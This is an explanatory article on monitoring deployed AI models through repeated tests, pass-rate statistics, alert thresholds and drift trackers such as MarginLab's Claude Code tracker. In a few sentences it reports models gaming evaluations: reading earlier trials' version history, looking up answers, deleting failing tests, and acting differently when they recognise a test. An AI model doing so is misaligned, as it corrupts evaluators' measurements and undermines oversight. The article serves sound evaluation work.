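# Periodic capability monitoring of deployed AI models: repeated tests, category counts and threshold alerts

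## How repeated tests show that a model has begun to succeed

Periodic capability monitoring means giving an AI model the same automated tasks at intervals, counting how many it completes in each category, and raising an alert when a count crosses a threshold set in advance. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers use it to detect when a model has begun to do something it could not do before, such as breaking into a certain kind of computer system. It also helps them notice when a model already on sale has become worse or its provider has replaced it without notice. Testers learn little from a single result and most from how results change from one date to the next.

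The practice is new. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, with more than 250 participants. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists how often to test among the questions participants left open. Participants also called for "deviation thresholds", which are agreed distances from a baseline (the earlier result used for comparison) at which someone has to investigate.

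### The monitoring cycle

A tester first chooses task categories, each a group of tasks that exercise one kind of ability, such as finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. For each category, the tester writes probes, which are tasks with an automatic check of success, given to the model in the same form every time. Probes for spotting a new ability should start with a pass rate near zero, and probes for spotting a decline should start near 100%. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* draws this distinction and adds that tasks can move from the first group to the second as models master them.

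According to Anthropic, when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. For example, the instructions may leave out a file name that the checker expects. A monitor that waits for first successes consists entirely of tasks the model always fails, so the tester needs a reference solution for each task, which is a known answer that passes the check. Without one, years of zero scores may only reflect a faulty checker.

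Next the tester fixes the computing budget for each attempt and the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, carries out its actions and records the result. The tester then schedules runs, each a complete pass through all the probes on one date. Runs on fixed dates catch changes that nobody announced, and extra runs after announced updates catch those changes sooner. Each probe needs several attempts, called trials, because a model's answers vary even when the tester turns its sampling randomness down to zero. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, points out that the provider's way of batching requests also affects the output. It advises testers to keep full logs of every trial, along with the model version, the provider and the settings. If the checker turns out to be faulty,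 the tester can use the logs to run old answers through a corrected version and keep the series usable.

After the run, the tester counts successes by category. If a count reaches the alert threshold, people read the transcripts of the successful trials. They sometimes find that the model passed without solving the task. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. Other models have looked up answers online or deleted the tests they were failing. Only an alert confirmed by this reading justifies closer study or, under some companies' safety frameworks, preparing stronger safeguards.

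### Why the results of a released model can move

A provider can change a model without changing its name. It can update the weights, or serve the same weights at lower numerical precision or with a shorter memory for the conversation. It can also change the product around the model. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product: a lower default for how much the model reasons (March 4 to April 7), a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning (March 26 to April 10), and an instruction to be brief (April 16 to 20). None of these affected the API, the interface through which other programs call the model, so a monitor that tested the model through the API would have shown no change. Anthropic's own tests also did not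 reproduce the problems at first, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop from the brevity instruction.

Scores can also rise without any change to the model, when someone connects it to better tools or lets it work for longer. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models with budgets ranging from small to very large, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the leading models' estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes at a stated rate, here 80%. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.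 In cyber and software work, therefore, a model that scores zero with a small budget may still succeed with a larger one.

Budget is one part of elicitation, the prompting, tools, training and computing power with which a tester brings out a model's best performance. Counts from different dates are comparable only if the prompts and the harness stay the same, but a prompt that suited last year's model may suit this year's badly, and the count may then stay flat even though the model has improved. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science holds that scoring should always stay the same, while how far prompts and settings should stay the same depends on what the tester wants to learn. For a monitor meant to catch new abilities, it makes sense to keep two series, one with fixed prompts and settings and one that the tester tunes afresh for each model. A rise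 in the fixed series suggests a change in the model or its service. If only the tuned series rises, the tester may just have become better at prompting.

Tuning also needs its own tasks, because testers who tune on the tasks they report will find improvement even when there is none. The network's guide suggests keeping a handful of items for exploration, using 70–80% of the rest for tuning, and keeping the other 20–30% unseen until the final measurement.

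### Ability and behaviour

A model's pass count can fall without any loss of ability, most obviously because the model refuses more often. Suppose a model passes 10 of 50 trials in a cyber category. The provider then tightens its safeguards, and the model declines 20 of the next 50 trials and passes 6 of the remaining 30. Its pass rate over all trials has dropped from 20% to 12%, but its rate over the trials it attempted is still 20%. A tester can see this by logging refusals separately. If refusals are counted as failures, the tester will report that the model has lost an ability that users can still reach by getting around the safeguards. The rate over attempted trials can also mislead, because the refusals may fall mainly on the hardest probes or the easiest. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists refusal behaviour among the properties that deserve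 their own monitored score.

Strict checks on answer format also distort scores. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce computations from published research. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other faults, a checker that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Anthropic reports that the score was 95% with the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness. Few new models bring a jump of that size. If a monitor's owner had repaired the checker between two runs without recomputing the baseline, the monitor would have shown a large gain in capability that had not occurred.

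Evaluators need to sort failures by cause, separating genuine mistakes from refusals, unreadable answers and crashes of the test machine. Keyword searches and a second language model can do much of the sorting, provided people check a sample of the labels. Failures are harder to sort when a model recognises the test and acts differently because of it, since some models do so without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Repeated failure therefore cannot prove that a model is unable to do a task, although a single genuine success proves that it can do the task under the test conditions.

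### What a count can establish

Let $p$ be the model's true pass rate on some kind of task, and suppose the tester makes $n$ independent trials. All of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

When $p$, the chance of success on each trial, is 2%, the chance of at least one success is 18% in ten trials, 64% in 50 and 95% in 150. Evaluators call this chance pass@k, where k is the number of trials. A tester who tries a task ten times will usually miss an ability that an attacker with 150 attempts would almost certainly find. Pass@k suits dangers where a single success is enough to cause harm. For a product that has to work every time, the useful measure is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which falls quickly as k grows. A model with a 75% pass rate succeeds on three attempts out of three only 42% of the time.

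The same formula can be used to estimate how high the pass rate $p$ could be when a model has failed every trial. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which $n$ straight failures would have a 5% chance. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$. After 50 straight failures, the true pass rate could still be as high as 6%, and after 150, as high as 2%. To claim that a model succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a success. An agent may use 50 million tokens per trial, so testing one category could take 150 billion tokens, which few testers will pay for.

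A rise from zero is still much easier to detect than a decline from the middle of the scale, because chance produces little variation when successes are rare. To detect a fall from 80% to 77% with the usual error rates (a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss), a tester needs nearly 3,000 independent trials in each run. Comparing the two runs probe by probe can reduce that number, because it removes the variation caused by some probes being harder than others. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of leading models, and a correlation of 0.5 would cut the number of trials by about half.

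### One alert rule worked through

Because checkers sometimes pass failed trials, a single recorded success is not enough to justify an alert for a new ability. Suppose a model has no ability in a category, each run has 50 trials, and the checker wrongly passes 1% of failures. The chance of at least one wrong pass in a run is $1-0.99^{50}$, so a tester who alerts on the first success would raise a false alarm in about 39% of runs.

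Requiring three passes reduces false alarms to about 1.4% of runs, but it also makes the test less sensitive. If only genuine successes are counted, a model with a true pass rate of 5% reaches three passes in 50 trials just 46% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% does so 89% of the time. The checker's wrong passes raise these figures to 58% and 92%, but this gain is questionable because some of those alerts depend partly on trials the model failed.

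The table's values come from the binomial distribution for the same 50 trials and checker, including wrong passes. The third column assumes 20 categories tested monthly, or 240 category results a year.

| Passes needed for an alert | False alarms, share of runs in one category | False alarms per year, 20 categories | True 5% rate caught in one run | True 10% rate caught in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
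| 1 | 39% | 95 | 95% | over 99% |
| 2 | 9% | 21 | 81% | 98% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 3.3 | 58% | 92% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.4 | 35% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.015% | 0.04 | 18% | 65% |

An alert rule that looks strict for a single category produces a false alarm every three or four months across the whole monitor, and the chance of a year without one is under 4%. Raising the threshold to four passes nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts two times out of three.

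Improving the checker helps more than refining the alert threshold. If the rate of wrong passes falls from 1% to 0.5%, the three-pass rule gives about one false alarm every two years instead of 3.3 a year, with only a small loss of sensitivity. Having a person read the passing transcripts also reduces false alarms. The whole monitor runs 12,000 trials a year and produces about 120 wrong passes, or ten a month. If the probes are short, one person can read ten transcripts in an afternoon, which makes it practical to alert on the first success. Reading transcripts from agents that run for hours takes much more work.

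### Repeated trials of one probe

All these figures assume independent trials, but repeated trials of the same probe are not independent evidence about a category. If a model reliably solves 5% of the tasks that might belong to a category and never solves the others, fifty different probes would include at least one solvable task 92% of the time. Ten probes with five trials each also make 50 trials, but they would include a solvable task only 40% of the time, because the repeats add no new tasks. The $3/n$ bound is therefore less informative about a category when trials repeat the same probes. Fifty failures on one probe limit the pass rate on that probe in that harness, but provide almost no evidence about neighbouring probes.

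Dependence between trials also makes the false-alarm figures unreliable. If the model has learned to use a loophole in one probe, all five trials of that probe pass, and a rule that alerts after three passes fires because of a single fault. The obvious fix is to require passes on three different probes. Trials that share a machine can also fail together, for example when a server runs short of memory. Anthropic therefore advises starting every trial from a clean environment.

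For popular benchmarks whose questions come in related groups, such as several questions on one passage of text, Anthropic found that the correct margin of error can be more than three times the margin calculated as if the questions were independent. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of independent observations, so a threefold difference means that 50 related questions provide about as much information as five or six unrelated ones. Statistical models that estimate each item's difficulty separately can recover some of the lost precision. NIST tried this on 22 leading models and three benchmarks and got correct estimates while wasting less data than simpler methods. Results by probe are also worth keeping because AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set, and gains on other tasks hide these losses in a category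 total.

### Many looks and the alarm time

Monitoring has no final run, so any rule with some chance of a false alarm will eventually produce one, and a 5% error rate for the whole test has no meaning. Statisticians instead describe a rule by how long it takes to raise an alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies this idea to errors within a single text, uses the two standard measures. These are the average run length, which is the mean number of looks before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the expected delay between a real change and the alarm. The three-pass rule has an average run length of about 72 looks. With monthly runs, the first false alarm would come after six years on average for one category, but in less than four months for 20 categories.

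The Bonferroni correction, the textbook method for handling many looks, divides the permitted error by the number of looks. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, each of the 240 looks may have an error of only 0.02%. An alarm then requires five passes, and each run has an 18% chance of catching a 5% ability. The correction is needlessly strict when looks overlap, as they do if a tester pools the last three months at every run. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, faced this problem with data from psychiatric patients' smartphones, where a program checks every day for a change in behaviour using days it has already examined. They limited the chance of at least one false alarm within a moving window, such as any 14 days. To find the cutoff, they simulated 1,000 records in which nothing changed,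 noted the most alarming result in each window, and chose the value that only the permitted share of windows crossed. In their simulations, this kept false alarms close to the target and caught more real changes than Bonferroni's correction, while a plain 5% test every day raised far too many false alarms over 14 days.

Sequential change detection goes further and lets evidence build up from run to run. Xie writes the alarm time as

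$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(Z_1,\dots,Z_t) > b\},$$

that is, the first date $t$ at which a statistic $W_t$, which the tester computes from all the results $Z_1$ to $Z_t$ so far, exceeds a line $b$. The tester chooses $b$ to limit false alarms while the model behaves as it did in the reference period. A classical choice for $W_t$ is the cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Each run adds a score that measures how much better its result fits a new ability than no ability, and the total never drops below zero.

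In the example above, with a 5% pass rate as the level to detect, a run with no passes scores −2.6, one pass scores −0.7, two score +1.1, three +2.9 and four +4.8. With the alarm threshold set at 4, four passes in one run trigger the alarm, as do three passes one month and two the next, but an isolated run with three passes does not. Across 20 categories, this rule gives just under one false alarm a year, compared with 3.3 for the three-pass rule, but it takes an average of 2.1 runs to detect a true 5% pass rate, compared with 1.7 for the three-pass rule.

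These figures depend on knowing what results look like when the model has not changed, and the assumed 1% rate of wrong passes by the checker is a guess until somebody measures it. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tracks the quality of a model's answers over long dialogues, sets its alarm threshold using only records without any change. A tester of commercial models has no such records, because the provider may have changed something at any time. The tester can instead run the whole set of probes many times against an open-weight model on their own machines, but this is an imperfect substitute because another model's wrong answers may pass the checker in different ways or less often.

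Once people confirm an alarm, the old baseline no longer describes the model. Martin and colleagues restart their procedure after each detected change and collect 14 days of new data before they test again. With monthly tests, collecting even three runs for a new baseline takes three months. If the provider updates the model more often than that, the monitor never has a settled baseline.

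## Daily trackers of released chatbots and coding agents

In the first half of 2023, many users were convinced that ChatGPT was getting worse, and researchers outside OpenAI began to test it repeatedly. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded its answers to questions from 21 language benchmarks at monthly and daily intervals. A widely reported study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared only two dates, testing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had frozen these versions and still offered them through its API.

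### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known result, reported in the first version of the paper, was that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had dropped by 95.2 points in three months. In *GPT-4 Isn't 95.2% Worse Now*, tercmd called this figure unfair to quote on its own. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained the flaw in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model would get full marks by always answering "prime" and none by always answering "composite". When they gave the same models 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite. In their view, the update had switched GPT-4's default guess, and neither version could do the task.

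Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. In the latest version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy drops from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rises from 49.6% to 76.2%. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on this balanced set, so the objection still applies to GPT-4 in June, which answered "composite" about 99% of the time. It does not apply to the March version, which must have recognised at least 68% of the composites to reach 84%, even if it got every prime right.

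The two tests gave different results because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, so that the model could not take shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. So in March, GPT-4 could recognise composites with a small factor but mostly guessed on the rest.

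When the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking, the March version of GPT-4 reasoned in writing and its replies averaged 638 characters, while the June version's replies averaged 4. Accuracy fell by 33 points between the two versions. When Chen and colleagues left out the request for step-by-step thinking, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. About three quarters of the 33-point drop therefore came from the June version ignoring an instruction that the March version had followed.

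The other tasks had nothing to do with primes, but most of their results also changed because GPT-4 answered differently.

| Task given to GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting "happy" numbers in a short interval | 83.6% correct | 35.2% correct | June version skipped the reasoning. Without a request to reason: 27.0% and 32.0% |
| Writing code for 50 easy problems | 52% ran as delivered | 10% ran as delivered | June version put formatting marks around the code. With the marks removed: 52% and 70% |
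| Answering questions through a search agent | 1.2% correct | 37.8% correct | March version often missed the reply format that the agent expected |
| Answering sensitive questions | 21% answered | 5% answered | June version refused more often |
| Answering opinion polls | 97.6% answered | 22.1% answered | June version declined to offer opinions |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% correct | 82.4% correct | 12.2% of answers differed between the versions |

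A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits ends at 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and then 1 + 0 = 1. On an eighth task, visual puzzles, both models improved by about two points.

For code, whether the model appears to improve or decline depends on whether the tester removes the formatting marks. The apparent improvement, from 26 to 35 problems solved out of 50 on each date, is also weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen. The medical exam shows the only clear drop that neither refusals nor formatting obviously explain, and there too the June version wrote much shorter answers. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

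Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later argued that the abilities were still there, but users needed slightly different prompts to bring them out. They also accepted that this does little to help someone whose software has stopped working. A company that runs GPT-4's code without editing it would lose most of its working output between March and June, even if the model had become a better programmer. A monitor for that company should count the formatting marks as failures, whereas a monitor of programming ability should remove them before testing the code.

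GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its poll answers between March and June. To see how much of that was chance, Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, a check worth copying. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Testers who cannot rerun a frozen version have to estimate this random variation from a formula.

### Fifty tasks a day through Claude Code

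MarginLab, which describes itself as independent of the model providers, has tested Anthropic's Claude Code every day since January 2026. Anthropic's account of its faults in the summer of 2025 prompted the project, according to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, which quotes MarginLab's own description. Each day MarginLab runs 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent changes real software and automated tests check the result. Scale AI's benchmark has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

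MarginLab always installs the latest release of Claude Code and adds no harness of its own. The pass rate it reports therefore depends on the model, Anthropic's harness and the state of the servers. When the rate changes, nobody outside Anthropic can tell which of the three caused it.

In late January 2026 the tracker issued an alert for a statistically significant decline in the pass rate of Opus 4.5, the model then in use. The rate over the past 30 days was about 54%, compared with a baseline of 58%. A daily result had to change by about 14 points to count as significant, and a weekly result by 5.6 points.

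The daily figure follows from the binomial formula. If each trial passes with probability $p$, the standard error of the pass rate over $n$ independent trials is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With $p = 0.58$ and $n = 50$, the standard error is 7.0 points and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 13.7 points. The margin falls to 5.2 points for a week (350 trials) and 2.5 points for 30 days (1,500 trials). A weekly threshold of 5.6 points corresponds to about 300 trials, as if one day were missing. A four-point drop can therefore be significant over a month even though it falls within the margin for a single day or week.

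A tester who wants to be fairly sure of catching a four-point drop, and not merely to have a chance at it, has to plan for more trials. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss, the number needed is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42} + 0.84\sqrt{0.54 \times 0.46}\right)^2}{(0.58-0.54)^2} \approx 1{,}200.$$

At 50 trials a day, this takes 24 days. The formula also treats the baseline as exactly 58%. If the tester has to measure the baseline too, with the same number of trials in both periods, each period needs about 2,400 trials, or 48 days.

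When the alert appeared, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News said that the tracker seemed to allow for uncertainty in only one of the two numbers it compared. Another noticed that the graph began on January 8. If the graph showed all the data, the "30-day" rate rested on at most 22 days, or 1,100 trials. With that many trials and an exactly known baseline, the margin is 2.9 points, so a four-point drop is significant. If the baseline also rests on 1,100 trials, the margin rises to 4.1 points and the drop just misses significance. If the baseline came from a single week of tests, the margin is about 6 points, and the alert is very weak evidence of a real decline.

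Daily results are easy to overread. An alert rule with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied every day, produces about 18 false alarms a year, half of them for apparent declines. Brown, in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, plots daily pass rates for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as candlesticks, the chart that traders use for share prices, with yesterday's rate as the opening price and today's as the close. This emphasizes the change from one day to the next, which is the noisiest comparison. With 50 trials a day and no change in the model, the rate would move by ten points or more from one day to the next about a third of the time.

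### Did the January fault cause the decline?

A member of the Claude Code team wrote in the Hacker News discussion that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the harness on January 26 and had rolled it back on January 28, as soon as the fault was found. These dates fit the alert poorly, though many readers took the reply as confirmation of it.

The fault affected at most three daily runs. If every other day stayed at the baseline, the pass rate on those three days would have had to drop by 40 points, from 58% to 18%, to lower a 30-day average by four points. If the data covered only 22 days, a 29-point drop would be enough. But another commenter, who asked how the difference could be significant, gave the lower figure on the page as 50%. Three days at 50% would lower the average by about one point. The rest of the decline must have had an earlier cause or been due to chance. One user reported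 trouble before January 26, but from memory.

The programmer who posts as antirez doubted that Anthropic was serving a weaker model. He argued that the drop was small and went up and down, whereas switching to a cheaper model on busy days would cause sharp steps in the curve. He suggested that the drop could come from ordinary updates to Claude Code or from experiments that give different users different versions. He also proposed running the cheaper model, Sonnet 4.5, on the same tasks. That comparison would be worth paying for because it would show how large a drop a switch could cause, though it would not reveal smaller cost-saving changes, such as a shorter reasoning budget.

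Anthropic's own tests did not stop the fault. In the copy of the discussion at frontpage, the same employee explained that harnesses are hard to evaluate because people use them for very different tasks and improving one behaviour can worsen another. The company had since added tests for this fault.

### Sample size and cost

A co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark that SWE-Bench Pro extends, thought much of the movement came from the small sample. He would run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Those 1,500 to 3,000 daily trials, as many as MarginLab collects in one or two months, would reveal a four-point drop within about a day.

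The obstacle to larger daily samples is cost. In an earlier Hacker News thread, from around January 10, MarginLab's maintainer told another user that the daily intervals were too wide to be very useful, that the weekly ones were better, and that larger samples were expensive. Fifty tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day through the API, so he ran them on a $200-a-month subscription. At the API price of $2 to $3 per trial, the co-author's design would cost between $3,000 and $9,000 a day. Few volunteers could pay that, and a company that gave the tracker free credits would know which account it used and could give that account better service.

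The co-author also wanted to average out disturbances such as overloaded servers. Some users objected that if Claude Code performs worse when the servers are busy, customers want to know. One of them sensibly suggested counting the result when a busy provider sends a request to a weaker configuration without telling the user, but not when it returns an explicit "overloaded" message, because a person would wait and try again. Spreading the 50 trials over the day would cost nothing extra and would stop the result from depending on one particular hour, but establishing a daily pattern would take many weeks of data.

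### Broken tasks, levels and trends

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken. The effect on a tracker depends on how the tasks are broken.

If 15 of the 50 tasks (30%) reject every solution, even correct ones, an observed pass rate of 58% means that the agent passes 83% of the 35 sound tasks, so the observed rate is 25 points too low. The trend keeps its direction but looks smaller, and a drop of 5.7 points on the sound tasks appears as a drop of only 4 points. If the broken tasks instead accept every solution, the agent passes 40% of the sound tasks, and the trend shrinks by the same factor.

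Tasks that always fail also add no noise from day to day. If MarginLab repeats the same 50 tasks and 15 of them can never pass, the daily margin is about 9 points instead of 14, and the tracker needs about ten days instead of 24 to detect the four-point drop. The binomial formula therefore overstates the noise for a fixed set of tasks, but it understates the noise when something affects a whole run at once, such as an hour of server problems. Several runs of an unchanged model, like those of Chen and colleagues, would show which effect is larger.

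Some tasks are misleading because passing them depends on a model's habits. For instance, a hidden test may expect a function name that the instructions never mention. A model that usually uses that name passes, then fails after an update changes its naming habits, even though it programs as well as before. In a set of 50 tasks, a four-point drop is two tasks, so two such tests could have caused the whole January decline. Similarly, a new default answer caused most of the well-known decline on prime numbers. Readers can rule this out only by comparing results task by task and reading the failed solutions to tasks the model used to pass.

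Automated tests can also pass solutions they should fail. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, claims in *Introducing FrontierCode* that its new benchmark has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition is advertising its own product, but other evidence supports the concern. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, compared automated passes on the older SWE-bench with the judgement of the software's maintainers. METR adjusted for the strictness of these maintainers, who accepted only 68% of known correct solutions, and found that they would still reject many of the agents' passing solutions. METR also has evidence that the agents' acceptable work is improving more slowly than their scores, but calls it only suggestive. There is therefore good reason to distrust the scores on such a benchmark,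 and weaker reason to distrust their long-term trend.

A broken task that behaves the same way every day does limited harm to a tracker of declines, but it matters more when models improve. If 30% of tasks can never be passed, the pass rate cannot rise above 70%, and a model that is still getting better will seem to have stopped improving.

### Faults that Anthropic's tests missed

Anthropic can run far more trials than any outsider, yet its tests have twice missed problems that customers noticed. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a shortcut for finding the most probable next words, which sometimes returned completely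 wrong words, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

The misrouting began on August 5 with 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it much more common, and it peaked at 16% of requests in one hour on August 31. Once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later requests in the conversation were likely to go there too, so some customers were affected repeatedly and others not at all. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

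A daily tracker could hardly have detected the early phase. If each trial had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted and every misrouted trial failed, which surely overstates the harm, a pass rate of 58% would drop by less than half a point. Detecting that drop reliably would take about 89,000 trials, or nearly five years at 50 a day. Even in the worst hour, the drop would have been at most 9 points, below MarginLab's daily threshold.

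Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations failed. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted word may not change the final result. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading the affected conversations. The company also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. It promised tests that distinguish working from broken systems more reliably, and continuous testing on the servers that customers use.

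The three Claude Code faults of spring 2026 came after these promises. MarginLab's design would have had very different chances of detecting each one. The lower reasoning default lasted 34 days, long enough for 1,700 trials at 50 a day. With a baseline near 58%, the tracker could have detected a drop of about 3.4 points, but Anthropic describes the loss in its own tests only as slight. The instruction to be brief caused a 3% drop, which would take about six weeks to detect at the same rate, but Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

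Automated trials would not have exposed the bug that discarded earlier reasoning, however many were run, because it started only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and a task that runs from start to finish never sits idle. Anthropic itself needed more than a week to find the cause, partly because an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most of the sessions its staff tried. Anthropic now wants more of its employees to use exactly the version that customers have. MarginLab has tested that version from the start, but catching this bug would also have required using it as customers do, with breaks of more than an hour.

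Customers eventually found these faults, and Anthropic credits those who sent reports through the product or posted examples that others could reproduce. Some customers were unhappy with the company, which told Fortune (2026) in its defense that the problems had specific technical causes and that it had documented them in full.

User reports can also serve as a separate monitor. *Introducing* (Benenson, 2026) presented Code Canary, which asks programmers after each session whether the agent finished the task, how good the code was and how many corrections they had to make. It pools the ratings by tool, programming language and kind of task, and collects neither code nor prompts. These ratings cover long sessions, pauses and large private projects that no fixed set of 50 tasks can reproduce. But the work changes along with the agent, because people give a tool harder jobs as they come to trust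 it, and a project that has grown for a month is harder to change.

Expectations also affect what users report. In the January discussion, a developer of another AI product recalled announcing improvements that, by mistake, had never been released. Users immediately thanked him for restoring the performance they had missed. Ratings are therefore more useful for deciding where to investigate than for measuring a decline. An investigator who finds a reproducible example can turn it into a new probe.

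By the time MarginLab was tracking Opus 4.6, it had begun recording tokens, cost, running time and the number of tool calls alongside the pass rate, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. Its pass-rate thresholds were then 13.8 points for 50 trials, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. The last two are slightly narrower than the plain binomial formula gives. The added measurements may well reveal a change sooner, because a token count gives more detail about each trial than a pass or failure does. If the default reasoning level were lowered, for example, the token count should fall on the first day. Similarly, a handful of replies would have shown that GPT-4 had stopped reasoning about prime numbers. A change in length does not always mean that performance has declined. GPT-4's code answers grew by a fifth between March and June 2023, while the code inside them solved more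 problems.

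## Cheap tests that detect a changed model

MarginLab has to run 50 long programming tasks a day to check whether Claude Code still passes as many as before. DailyBench, a similar project that tested five models four times a day on a small set of benchmarks, closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A tester can spend far less by checking only whether an endpoint, the network address through which a provider serves a particular model, still produces the same kind of output, rather than measuring the model's ability. The prompts for such a test don't need correct answers, so a prompt can be a single letter.

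### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from an endpoint with answers from a reference. The reference can be the published weights on the tester's own machine, or the same endpoint at an earlier date. In their main test, 25 prompts each asked the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and they collected about ten continuations per prompt from each source. They then counted the positions at which two continuations matched. If $\bar k_{AA}$ is the average number of matches between two answers from source A, $\bar k_{BB}$ the same for source B, and $\bar k_{AB}$ the average across the two sources, the distance between the sources is

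$$\bar k_{AA} + \bar k_{BB} - 2\bar k_{AB}.$$

If both sources serve the same model, this is close to zero.

In summer 2024, researchers including Percy Liang tested 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than $1. Liang had co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, and all of its endpoints passed. The researchers disclosed his connection and shared no results with any provider before publication.

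Some of the 11 may still have served the right weights. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took five small models and changed only the system prompt, the instructions that a provider places before the user's text. Model equality testing then reported a different model in 10 of 15 comparisons. For three of the five models, a system prompt of a single space was enough to produce this result. Providers often add such text. Of 75 endpoints that Wang and colleagues scanned on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 44% departed from the model's official conversation template.

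### Log-probability tracking

Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually 5 to 20 of them. (A probability of 50% has a log probability of −0.69, and one of 5% has −3.0.) Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) read these values directly in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, whereas Gao and colleagues had to infer changes in the probabilities from many sampled words.

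Their tester sends the letter "x", requests one token of output and records the log probabilities that come with it. After several repeats, ten in the laboratory tests, the tester averages the values for each token. When a token is missing from one reply's list, the tester fills in the lowest value in that list, since the true value cannot be higher. The tester does the same on a later date and computes

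$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|,$$

where $m$ is the number of different tokens seen, $\bar a_i$ is the average log probability of token $i$ on the first date, and $\bar b_i$ is its average on the second. If one token moves from −0.5 to −0.7 and another from −1.5 to −1.2, $S$ is 0.25.

$S$ is almost never zero, because batching and differences between chips make the values fluctuate even when the provider has changed nothing. The tester uses a permutation test to find out how large $S$ gets by chance. The tester pools the replies from both dates, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, computes $S$ again, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give an $S$ at least as large as the real one, the difference between the dates is significant at the 5% level.

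### Accuracy and cost in the laboratory

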